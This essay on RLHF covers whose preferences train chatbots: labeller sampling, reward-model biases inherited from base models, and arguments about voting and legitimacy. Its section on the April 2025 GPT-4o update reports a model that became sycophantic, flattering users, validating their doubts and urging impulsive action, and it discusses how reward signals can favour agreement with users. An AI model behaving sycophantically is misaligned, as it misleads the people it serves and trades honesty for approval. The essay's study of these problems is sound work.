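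OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted amendments, and kept those that brought its own rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

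OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some for the next version of the Spec, deferred others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of priority. Its caution mostly concerned harms that a person ranking four replies has no reason to consider. For instance, someone may see nothing wrong with one persuasive political message without thinking about what happens when a system writes millions of them for different voters. OpenAI also says participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent.

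This is a reasonable objection to treating the rankings as a vote, but OpenAI could have put the argument to the participants and asked them again. It did not show them the final proposals either. According to Coyne, labellers have authority over a system only if they are a random or representative group and the designers consent to it. Here, OpenAI kept the final decision on every change. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in public feedback of this kind.

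### How far paid samples stand in for a public

The most useful experiment would take equal numbers of labels from a developer's usual contractors and from a cross-section of the public, train two otherwise identical models, and have a fresh sample of the public compare them. None of these trials did this. Ali and colleagues came closest, but the gaps they found, of 3.5 to 4.9 points, apply only to replies about gender, as scored by a language model. It is uncertain whether the choice of labellers has a similar effect on other subjects. OpenAI's results suggest that it would matter more for political and sexual content, where participants disagreed with the rules OpenAI's staff had written, than for honesty.

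The samples were broader than InstructGPT's labelling team, where no survey respondent was 65 or older. But people who sign up for paid online studies have internet access, spare time and some ease with computers. Matching them to the census on age and gender does not correct for this, because a 70-year-old on Prolific may have little else in common with most 70-year-olds. PRISM and OpenAI's study also required English, and PRISM's participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

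Some designers narrowed their samples further for practical reasons. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. They thought the filter would do little harm, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But about two in five had not, and AI can still affect them, for example when a landlord uses a chatbot to write complaints about them. When PRISM's participants returned in 2025, only 2 per cent had never used a language model.

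Of these samples, YouGov's represent whole countries best, but YouGov's participants only answered a survey. Community Alignment's labellers came from a commercial platform, and 2,215 of the 3,603 belong to subsets that Meta balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

Even a large sample can measure the views of small groups poorly. A random sample of 1,000 people would give the share who prefer one reply, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. For a minority that makes up 5 per cent of the population, the same sample contains about 50 people, and the margin grows to about 14 points. If that minority split 60 to 40 in favour of a reply, most of those sampled could still be against it. Designers who want to know what small groups think have to recruit extra people from those groups, so they have to decide beforehand which groups matter.

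## What released models show about the labels behind them

Outsiders rarely see a developer's labels, but they can question released models, and download and examine some of them. Several research groups have therefore tried to use a model's behaviour to infer the preferences that shaped it.

In the idealised case, this takes only a little algebra. If training reaches the exact optimum, the formula that gives the policy from the scores also gives the scores from the policy:

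score of a reply = β × ln(probability under the trained policy ÷ probability under the starting model) + a constant

An observer who doesn't know β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, can't tell a divided pool of labellers from a nearly unanimous one. Suppose the starting model writes the warm and brisk replies to the panicking speaker equally often, and the trained model writes the warm one 64 times as often as the brisk one. If β is one third, the gap between the replies' scores is ln 4, which fits labellers who chose the warm reply 80 per cent of the time. If β is 1, the gap is ln 64, and they must have chosen it 98 per cent of the time.

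Real models are harder to interpret because labels are only one of the things that shape them. A chatbot may comfort people because comfort is common in the text it first learned from, because the demonstrations it was trained on were kind, because the designers told labellers to reward empathy, or because a written principle requires it. Researchers usually narrow down the cause by comparing a *base model*, which has only learned to predict ordinary text (a stage called pretraining), with a version that has had further training. Differences between the two must come from the later training, but that usually includes demonstrations and safety training as well as comparisons.

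### Opinion surveys put to models

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research's polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer, and compared these probabilities with the shares of people who had chosen each answer. For each question,

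agreement = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers ÷ the largest possible distance)

The distance is the average number of steps the answers would have to move along the scale to match. If everybody answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model puts all its probability on the next option, agreement is 0.67. If the model puts it all on "not at all", agreement is zero.

On most topics, the models differed from the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Among 60 demographic groups, the models tuned on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people, while the base models were closest to other groups. One tuned model, text-davinci-003, assigned more than 99 per cent probability to approving of Joe Biden.

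OpenAI's tuned model text-davinci-003 was less like both liberals and very conservative people than the base model davinci was. Agreement with liberals was 0.774 for davinci and 0.721 for text-davinci-003. The difference was larger for very conservative people, with agreement of 0.772 for davinci and 0.661 for text-davinci-003.

Part of the reason may be that tuned models concentrate their probability on one answer. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that divides its probability equally scores 0.9, while a model that always gives the group's majority answer scores 0.6. Low agreement can therefore come from a weak drift penalty, even if the labellers were perfectly representative.

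The results also seem to fit what OpenAI recorded about InstructGPT's labellers, who were mostly young graduates. But Santurkar and colleagues found that all the models, including the base models, represented people over 65 poorly, so labels cannot fully explain the results. Some of the tuned models learned from human feedback through supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning.

Later surveys mostly agree on the direction of the lean. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) reviews several that found tuned models to be left-leaning. It also cites three studies in which the answers changed with the exact wording, for instance when "agree or disagree" became "disagree or agree". Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with different prompts and reordered answers, so their main pattern doesn't depend on one format. Sensitivity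 to wording is a bigger problem for comparisons between base and tuned models. Lerner and Yvon cite a 2026 study by Labat and colleagues in which base models' answers varied too much with the phrasing for surveys to measure their bias. Without a reliable measurement from before tuning, surveys can't show how far tuning moved a model's opinions.

Newer models are still sensitive to wording. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) surveyed 12 models over four months with more than 12,000 questions. A model's predictions for different exit-poll questions implied different things about the electorate. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether surveys of models' cultural values give stable results, whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts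 can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They report significant limitations.

Changing the person a model is asked to imitate may affect its answers less than changing the wording. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt moved a model's answers to Pew questions by less than 2 per cent of their error. The movement was not reliably towards the group's real answers, and changing race had the least effect. These studies used different models and methods, but together they suggest that asking a model survey questions is a poor way to find out whose opinions it reflects.

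Lerner and Yvon measured how much probability five base models and their tuned counterparts gave to texts by political parties, rather than asking the models survey questions. For each model, they scored five families of parties from 0 to 4, averaged over ten languages. A model that treated all five equally would give each a 2. Social democratic parties scored 3.0 to 3.3, while nationalist and radical-right parties scored 0.4 to 0.8. Conservative parties (2.4 to 3.1) scored higher than socialist and other left parties (1.5 to 2.2), so the pattern is not a simple lean to the left. Tuning hardly changed the scores, so Lerner and Yvon attribute the differences to pretraining.

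Lerner and Yvon's method measures how well a model predicts a party's language, but a model can predict a manifesto well and still argue against it when asked. They say it is trivial to fine-tune a model to give a chosen answer to a particular question. Labels could therefore determine what a chatbot says about abortion while hardly affecting how well it predicts speeches in parliament.

### What reward models carry over from base models

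A reward model should be better evidence of labellers' preferences, because designers fit it directly to the comparisons. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten publicly available reward models. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens per model. Models with similar training produced quite different rankings.

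The reward models also gave low scores to words for some groups of people. In one model, "blacks" was among the lowest-scoring answers, along with "killers" and "massacres". The researchers suggest that this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. When labellers reject a racist reply, they also reject a text that mentions the group it insults, and the reward model may learn to penalise the mention. If so, the low score came from the labellers' objections to racism, and it would be wrong to infer from it that they held racist views.

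Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked how much of the variation between reward models comes from the language models they are built on. They compared reward models based on Meta's Llama with others based on Google's Gemma, including a pair that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. In that pair, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

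The researchers tested this more widely with 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two kinds. *Agency* words, such as "success", concern individual goals, and *communion* words, such as "friends", concern relationships. The Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words on average and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The researchers found the same difference between the original Llama and Gemma base models, which had not yet been trained on anybody's comparisons.

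The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring them close together, more than the 86,000 in Anthropic's first dataset, although other models may need a different number. Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. A gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but their method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

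This is strong evidence that reward models already have leanings before they are trained on comparisons, but weaker evidence that the base model overrides labellers' clear preferences. Few labellers ever compare one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world, so their comparisons give little information about which answer should score higher. The experiments suggest that in such cases much of the score comes from the base model. Labellers' answers probably matter much more for choices they often face, such as how polite a reply should be.

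The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, and fuller training might remove more of the base model's influence. However, they found that the difference between Llama and Gemma generally grew with model size.

The choice of base model can affect the final system in two ways. It influences the reward model's scores, and the drift penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model, which has its own leanings. A developer that replaced all its labellers but kept its base model would leave both influences in place.

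### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a developer adds a new source of feedback. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

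In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety, compliance with the Model Spec and whether users like the replies. The GPT‑4o update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and had changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

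An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.4 and 1.0. If the ratings count half as much as the primary signal, the honest reply wins by 1.2 to 1.1. If they count equally, the flattering reply wins by 1.6 to 1.4, though only the weighting has changed.

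A thumbs-up rates a single reply without comparing it to another. Someone panicking about a presentation may well approve when ChatGPT tells them they will be brilliant, but their click doesn't show whether they would have preferred franker advice, because they never saw any. The click also records how they feel before the talk, so it can't reflect how the talk went. A contractor comparing two replies can see what the flattering one leaves out, and has instructions about what to reward. Users have no such instructions, and they judge replies to their own problems.

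OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. In a small user trial, it looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. These measure much the same kind of approval as the new signal rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. Its automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy, which the Model Spec discouraged. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

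Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it was changing how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. It kept using feedback from users, which is sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

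The incident is good evidence that moving some of the judging from instructed contractors to users changes what training rewards. It doesn't show how much of the change came from who was judging and how much from the one-click format. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and reported no test of the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

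Comparisons do not prevent sycophancy either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing comparison data and found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. They also describe a mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which training increases agreement with users if the agreeable replies score higher than the others the starting model already tends to write. By that account, a small bias in the labels can be enough to increase agreement, whoever supplied them.

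### Overused words

Chatbots' overuse of certain words seems to be more direct evidence of the labellers' influence. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had suddenly become more common in abstracts of biomedical papers. "Delves", for instance, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words between 2020 and 2024. The words were much rarer in other scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's writing, so the overuse probably didn't come from the training text, although nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what ChatGPT learned from.

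That left human feedback as a possible cause. Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words, but the result was inconclusive. Participants disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. The researchers had also made ChatGPT force the words into the text, which could easily have made the writing worse.

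Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), first compared how a base version of Llama 3.2 and its tuned version continued the same 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. The researchers then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire labellers, and asked them to choose between paired abstracts of similar length. One abstract in each pair contained more of the words the tuned model favoured, and participants chose it 52.4 per cent of the time.

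Juzek and Ward argue that training can turn such slight preferences into heavy overuse, but the formula for the trained policy only partly supports this. A split of 52.4 to 47.6 gives odds of about 1.1 to 1, and with β at 0.1 the trained model would write the wordier version about 2.6 times as often as the other. That is far less than the eightyfold increase in "nuanced", and participants chose the abstracts that contained "nuanced" only 46.6 per cent of the time.

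Even the 52.4 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. The researchers found it significant using a test that assumes all 4,039 judgements were independent, although each participant made up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but they tested its result against zero when they should have tested it against 50 per cent. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an even split is within the margin of error.

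Llama's tuning could have encouraged these words in other ways. Juzek and Ward point out that the tuned model had also gone through instruction tuning and safety training, though they know of no evidence that either leads to overused words. The words could also have come from demonstrations. OpenAI says it fine-tunes its models on replies written by people or by existing models, and if other developers do the same, one model's verbal habits could pass to the next without a labeller choosing them. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes to human feedback another habit, the emphatic correction in which a model denies one thing to assert another. The paper acknowledges that this is an inference, because it does not compare models before and after such training.

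The claim that "delve" reflects labellers' regional English is weaker still. A 2024 Guardian column by Alex Hern suggested that the word was more common in Nigerian English, which some labellers speak. Juzek and Ward checked a collection of texts in different varieties of English and found no sign that the overused words were especially common in any of them. Their check could not have ruled the idea out, because the collection had only about a million words of text for most varieties. In biomedical abstracts from 2020, all forms of "delve" together appeared about once per million words. At that rate, a million-word sample from a variety that used the word three times as often would be expected to contain only three examples.

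Neither experiment tested the regional explanation, because neither included a comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward suggest two alternatives. Labellers tend to be young, and they may favour words that are becoming more common, as nearly all the overused words already were before ChatGPT. The other possibility is that people who have to judge unfamiliar text quickly take certain words as a sign of quality, so hurried labellers anywhere might favour them. Showing the same pairs of abstracts to people of different ages in Lagos and London, with and without a time limit, would help to separate these explanations.

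## Arguments about whose preferences should count

The researchers who built InstructGPT wrote that they were aligning it "to our preferences", meaning their own as the study's designers. They did not claim that they, their labellers or OpenAI's customers were the right people to consult, and they could not have found out who was by collecting more labels. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that studying what people choose cannot by itself show what a system ought to do, because people can be mistaken. A designer needs a moral argument as well as data to decide which moral expert a system should learn from or, if it should learn from everyone, whether "everyone" includes sociopaths.

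### Three roles for labellers

Coyne argues that designers seldom say what they want labellers' judgements for, and describes three possible roles. In the *extension* role, labellers apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to settle. If the designers think a labeller got one wrong, they have no reason to defer to her. In the *evidence* role, labellers know something the designers don't, either about the facts or about what a community thinks, so designers who ignored their answers would be reasoning badly. In the *authority* role, labellers' answers bind the designers because of who the labellers are, as an election result binds people who voted for the loser.

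Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a best man's speech, and the chatbot includes a joke about the groom's stammer. The designers ask 100 labellers whether the joke is offensive, and 35 say it is. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to this question. It has two rows for evidence because knowing what a community thinks is different from knowing how a joke affects people.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
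|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | "Does this joke fit company policy?" | Against the designers' own answers, or by agreement among labellers | Majority vote |
| Evidence about the community | A cross-section, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Not by agreement, since real differences are part of the answer | Keep the percentage |
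| Evidence about harm | People with relevant knowledge, such as people who stammer | "Given what you know, would this joke hurt people?" | By agreement among labellers | Usually a majority vote |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to tell this joke?" | Not by agreement | By whatever rule is fair, perhaps a majority vote |

If the labellers' role is to extend the designers' judgement, and the designers think the joke is fine, the 35 who objected made mistakes. If their role is to provide evidence about the community, the finding is that 35 per cent object, and a majority vote would discard it. The designers would still have to decide whether the chatbot should tell the joke, avoid it, or first ask whether the groom jokes about his stammer himself. If the labellers have authority and majority rule is the agreed procedure, the chatbot may tell the joke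 even if every designer finds it cruel.

Coyne thinks offensiveness usually depends on community standards, and so recommends treating labellers' answers as evidence of those standards. Whatever role designers give labellers, they need to explain it to them. In part of its instructions for InstructGPT, OpenAI asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless without saying by whose standard. A labeller who finds a joke harmless, but expects most people to wince at it and suspects the company would rather avoid it, could honestly answer either way. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why labellers agree so little. That is plausible for jokes, but less so for the many disputes about length and layout.

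### Choices that a company only appears to hand over

Using labellers both as an authority and as an extension of the designers can defeat both purposes. Their authority depends on being independent of the designers, but making them an extension involves selecting and correcting them until they agree with the designers. Suppose a company recruits 1,000 people who represent the public, and 550 of them think its chatbot should not joke about stammers. Before asking for their views, the company gives them a short test on humour, marks it against its own answers, and drops everyone who scores badly. This removes 250 of the 550 objectors and 50 of the other 450 people. Of the 700 who remain, 400 (57 per cent) accept such jokes. The company can now truthfully announce that it recruited a representative sample and that most of those who completed the study accepted the jokes.

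Coyne likens this kind of practice to *agency laundering*. The company advertises a process in which other people decide, but it keeps much of the control and appears to have passed on some of the responsibility for any harm. A groom who complained about the joke would hear that the public had approved it, when in fact the public had disapproved.

Some combinations make sense. If designers only want to follow the community's standards, labellers who report those standards also extend the designers' preferences. Evidence and authority can also go together. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court picked the jurors at random.

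Coyne finds minor inconsistencies in both of the best-documented projects from 2022. OpenAI mainly selected labellers who agreed with its researchers, but also asked how well they could spot text that would upset particular groups. Anthropic wanted its workers' own judgement, but discussed hard cases with them on Slack. The criticism of OpenAI seems too severe. If its researchers wanted a model that avoided offending groups they did not belong to, it made sense to look for people who could recognise such offence. A company that asks the public for advice and openly keeps the final decision, as OpenAI did with its Model Spec, is also not passing off its own preferences as the public's.

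Coyne argues that labellers could have real authority over a company even though the company recruits and pays them, since governments create independent agencies, some of which supervise the government itself. The comparison holds only if the company cannot drop the panel for giving an unwelcome answer. A company that wanted its labellers to have authority would therefore need to publish the question, the voting rule and how it would select the labellers beforehand, and say what it would do with the result.

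### What designers must decide before anyone votes

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposes settling the ethical dilemmas of self-driving cars by vote, because centuries of philosophical debate have not produced a formal statement of the correct principles for a machine to follow. The system would learn a model of voters' preferences and apply a voting rule to those preferences whenever a dilemma arises.

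*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes three reasons for basing an AI's ethics on people's combined views: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, designers may prefer not to wrestle with ethics themselves, and crowds may judge better than individuals. The claim about crowds needs an independent standard of "better", which designers lack when they turn to a vote. Baum argues that designers can't avoid ethics either, because they have to decide whose views count (*standing*), how to *measure* those views, and how to *aggregate* them into one. Someone has to make these decisions before the process can begin. Where women won the vote, for example, an all-male electorate or its representatives had to agree to give it to them.

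Users' preferences are the easiest to include, but a system that learns only from its users leaves out everyone else's. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13 per cent per mile depending on their programming. Passengers might train a car to hurry, and everyone else would breathe the extra pollution. Similarly, a landlord's rating of a complaint that a chatbot wrote for him doesn't measure whether the complaint was fair to his tenant. Designers could ask tenants as well, but most of the people affected by a widely used system may never deal with it directly.

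Even one user's view depends on how designers measure it. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy. A designer could argue that either method reveals what she really values, and if he picks the one that gives the result he likes, he has made the ethical choice himself. Comparisons also limit what labellers can express, because someone choosing between two replies to a distressed person cannot say that a machine should not be answering at all. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking the people concerned, before development starts, whether a machine should answer.

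Children could make simple comparisons, but a child's preference for a chatbot that does her homework is a poor guide to what is good for her. Designers might let parents answer for their children, since children have a large stake in the outcome and about a quarter of all people were under 15 when Baum wrote. But parents may not share their children's views. Young people are on average more accepting of gay and transgender people, for instance, so using only adults' comparisons could move a chatbot's answers on that subject away from what its younger users think.

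Future people cannot tell us their preferences, and people alive now are unreliable substitutes. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. The yearly discount rate ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. At −6 per cent, damage of 100 units in ten years counts as about 186 units today (100 ÷ 0.94¹⁰), while at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. Some of the variation came from what researchers asked about, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from how they asked.

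A designer who wants to include animals can watch their behaviour or scan their brains, but then has to guess what the results mean. Baum gives the example of a farm robot that may treat livestock more callously than human farmhands would if it learns only from farm managers. If it also learns from the animals, it may treat them better or, in the extreme case, conclude that it should set them free. In practice someone would have to speak for the animals, and the choice of spokesperson could determine the outcome.

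Equal votes are hard to defend if future people and animals count. Future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive, so giving each of them one vote would leave the present generation with almost no influence. Designers could give animals smaller votes because their minds are simpler, but by that reasoning humans should have smaller votes than any being with a more sophisticated mind. Without a rule about how many votes each person gets, the most active people have the most influence. In 2016, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to be obscene from a minority of Twitter users who kept talking to it.

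Baum concludes that voting can reduce how far designers impose their own views but can't prevent it, which weakens the case for voting and strengthens the case for building in a moral view from the start. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (a different Baum), similarly argue that combining people's views moves the moral commitments elsewhere, often where outsiders cannot see them. Both are right that a vote doesn't remove the designers' moral choices. But a designer who decides that tenants get a vote imposes much less than one who decides what a chatbot may say about tenants, because the tenants may choose something she didn't expect.

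Bachmann and colleagues propose that the public decide how much weight each group's preferences get, for instance through a council advised by experts. Somebody would still have to appoint the council, which is a reason to use bodies that already answer to people outside the company, such as elected legislatures. However, legislatures do not represent foreigners, children or animals very well.

### Principles that people with different values could accept

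Gabriel looks for agreement on principles instead of adding up judgements. He starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live, and that evidence and argument alone will not bring them to agree. So even a designer who had found the true moral theory could not convince everybody of it. If she built a powerful system around it anyway, she would impose her values on people who reject them, which Gabriel regards as a form of domination. He concludes that designers should look for principles that people could accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality.

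One way to find shared principles is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Some people believe in human rights because they think life is sacred, others because rights have proved good at preventing suffering. Gabriel sees human rights as a promising basis for AI, but notes that people agree most on what nobody may do to others, such as physical violence, and much less on what people must provide for one another. The most widely shared principles therefore give little guidance about everyday replies. Ethical codes for AI have a similar problem. He cites a review of 84 documents that converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed considerably over what the principles meant. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa and South and Central America were among the underrepresented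 regions.

Another approach uses Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, in which people choose rules for AI without knowing who they are, what they believe or how rich they will be. Gabriel thinks people in this position would want safe systems, would forbid actions that benefit nobody, and might insist that AI help the worst-off most. In the case of the stammer joke, someone who might turn out to be the groom, the best man or a guest who stammers would probably accept the joke if the groom tells such jokes himself, and otherwise reject it. That is a better answer than "65 to 35" because it depends on a fact about the groom that the labellers never learned. But a designer who imagines what everyone would choose may end up with her own opinion.

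Actual votes and public discussion are a check on this. Gabriel adds that they can give a principle *legitimacy* that a good argument alone cannot, because people have endorsed it. He accepts that using them brings back the difficulties of voting, including who takes part and how to count their votes.

The whole approach depends on the view that people are free and equal, a moral view that some people reject. But a process that gave some people's beliefs less weight from the start would be much harder to justify to them. A more practical worry is that widely held moral beliefs can be wrong. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since past societies widely accepted serious injustices. Of his three approaches, the search for existing agreement is the most vulnerable to this problem, whereas people choosing behind an imagined veil of ignorance could reject something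 that almost everyone currently accepts.

### The case against preferences as the target

A more radical criticism is that designers should not be aiming at preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject three assumptions that they find in most work on the subject, namely that preferences adequately represent what people value, that rational behaviour means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that a system aligned with people's preferences will be safe and act on their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* supports their description of the field. Most of the 94 papers it reviewed on aligning AI with values did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) says that most widely used AI systems still rest on the same assumption.

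Gabriel gives three reasons to doubt that it would be ethical to follow the preferences people reveal in their behaviour. People may want things that harm them, because of addiction, ignorance or a strong bias towards the present. They also have preferences about how others should live, so counting every preference would let a disapproving majority restrict a neighbour's private life. Finally, people who have had little may learn not to want more. For example, a tenant whose landlords have never repaired anything may be satisfied with a chatbot that tells her to buy a heater.

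Designers could try to work out what people would want if they were rational and well informed. That would correct simple mistakes, but a well-informed person can still be malicious. The designers would also have to decide which preferences count as errors.

The preferences that an AI is trained to satisfy may also change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes research in which people and AI systems shape one another over time. If a chatbot gradually makes its users fonder of flattery, they will later rate it as giving them what they want. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could also deliberately change a society to influence an AI built on its values, in the extreme case through policies on births or even genocide.

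Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these norms. The proposal has a clear advantage for people who never supply labels. For example, if assistants follow the norm that a complaint should not include invented facts about its subject, the tenant is protected whatever the landlord prefers, even if no labeller has ever rented a home. The proposal also explains why a good assistant would ask about the groom before joking about his stammer, since a considerate human speechwriter would do the same.

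But the norms of a general-purpose assistant are far from obvious. Doctors and lawyers have had centuries to argue about their duties, while chatbots have existed in their present form for only a few years, and the same one may act as both a tutor and a confidant. The norms would therefore have to come mostly from the negotiation, and people would already have preferences about them when it began. Designers would also face Baum's decisions again, starting with who takes part.

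Someone choosing a rule for an AI system has to think about how it would affect her when other people use the system, and negotiating the rule gives her a chance to hear their reasons. She can choose between two replies without doing either. Comparisons would still be useful in a system built on norms, as evidence of whether a reply meets an agreed norm.

### The case for preferences

The first argument for following people's preferences is that it respects them as the best judges of what they want. Adults are normally entitled to run their own lives, even badly. Under John Stuart Mill's *harm principle*, which Gabriel cites as one way to combine freedom with limits, people should be free to act as they wish unless they would harm somebody else. On this view, a nervous speaker who wants brisk advice should get it, even if a psychologist thinks comfort would do her more good.

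Defenders also distrust whoever would overrule people's preferences. Anyone who sets a preference aside has to be able to tell good preferences from bad ones and be willing to use that power for the other person's benefit. A company that profits from its users' attention may lack both the ability and the willingness. Baum cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that the people who program an AI have no automatic right to more say than others. Even excluding obviously antisocial people is hard, because ideas about who is mad or unfit have changed so much over time.

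A system built on what people would believe after long reflection might still adopt conclusions that nearly everyone now finds appalling. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned that having children is wrong, which would mean that humanity should die out. Widely shared opinions have been wrong before, so this doesn't prove that Benatar is mistaken, but it gives designers a reason to be cautious about replacing what people want with what a theory implies they ought to want.

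These arguments defend letting people decide what is good for their own lives, which RLHF often fails to do. A labeller choosing between two replies to a nervous speaker is judging what is good for somebody else, under a company's instructions, and the speaker has no part in it. Respect for people's judgement is therefore a reason to let the speaker choose how much comfort she gets, but it gives little support to a stranger's preference about how to treat her. The argument from distrust applies better to RLHF, since a varied pool of labellers may at least stop a few designers from imposing their tastes on everyone.

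Critics can accept most of this and still deny that every recorded choice deserves respect. Someone who approves of a flattering reply may care more about giving a good presentation, and following her clicks would frustrate that wish. The defender's best response is to ask her which she wants and let her change the setting. That works for wishes about her own life, but it doesn't help the tenant, who needs protection from someone else's preferences.

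### Experts and representatives

Coyne's roles help separate questions for experts from questions for the public. Whether a dose of a medicine is safe does not depend on anyone's opinion, so designers should ask people who know. A large crowd is useful here only if its members tend to be right. Under the *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, a majority becomes more reliable as it grows if each person independently has a better than even chance of being correct, and less reliable if the chance is worse than even. If each of 101 people has a 40 per cent chance of judging a dose correctly, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time.

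For questions about harm, the experts may be the people who experience it. Even a large representative sample would include only a few people who stammer. They would have a fair share of the votes, but there might be too few of them to show the range of ways that jokes about stammering hurt. Coyne therefore distinguishes *representation*, where the pool mirrors the population, from *diversity*, where it covers a wide range of relevant experience. A designer looking for unforeseen harms should recruit more people who stammer than their share of the population. A designer who wants a legitimate decision has a stronger reason to keep the pool proportional, but may still reserve some influence for very small groups.

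It is harder to decide who should label political questions. Coyne asks whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, and recommends letting representative labellers decide. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the choice of whether to refuse raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This seems the weakest of the recommendations. If the labellers voted for refusal, they would deprive users of a true answer they had asked for, and the people most likely to vote that way would be those who disliked the truth. The case for democratic authority is much stronger when a question depends on values, such as whether a chatbot should volunteer its own opinion about abortion.

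### Majorities, minorities and personal models

Majority rule is a reasonable default for a group of equals who have to settle on one answer. Coyne notes that people who lose one vote may win the next, which gives them a reason to accept the result. But people who stammer would lose every vote about jokes at their expense if most other people found those jokes funny.

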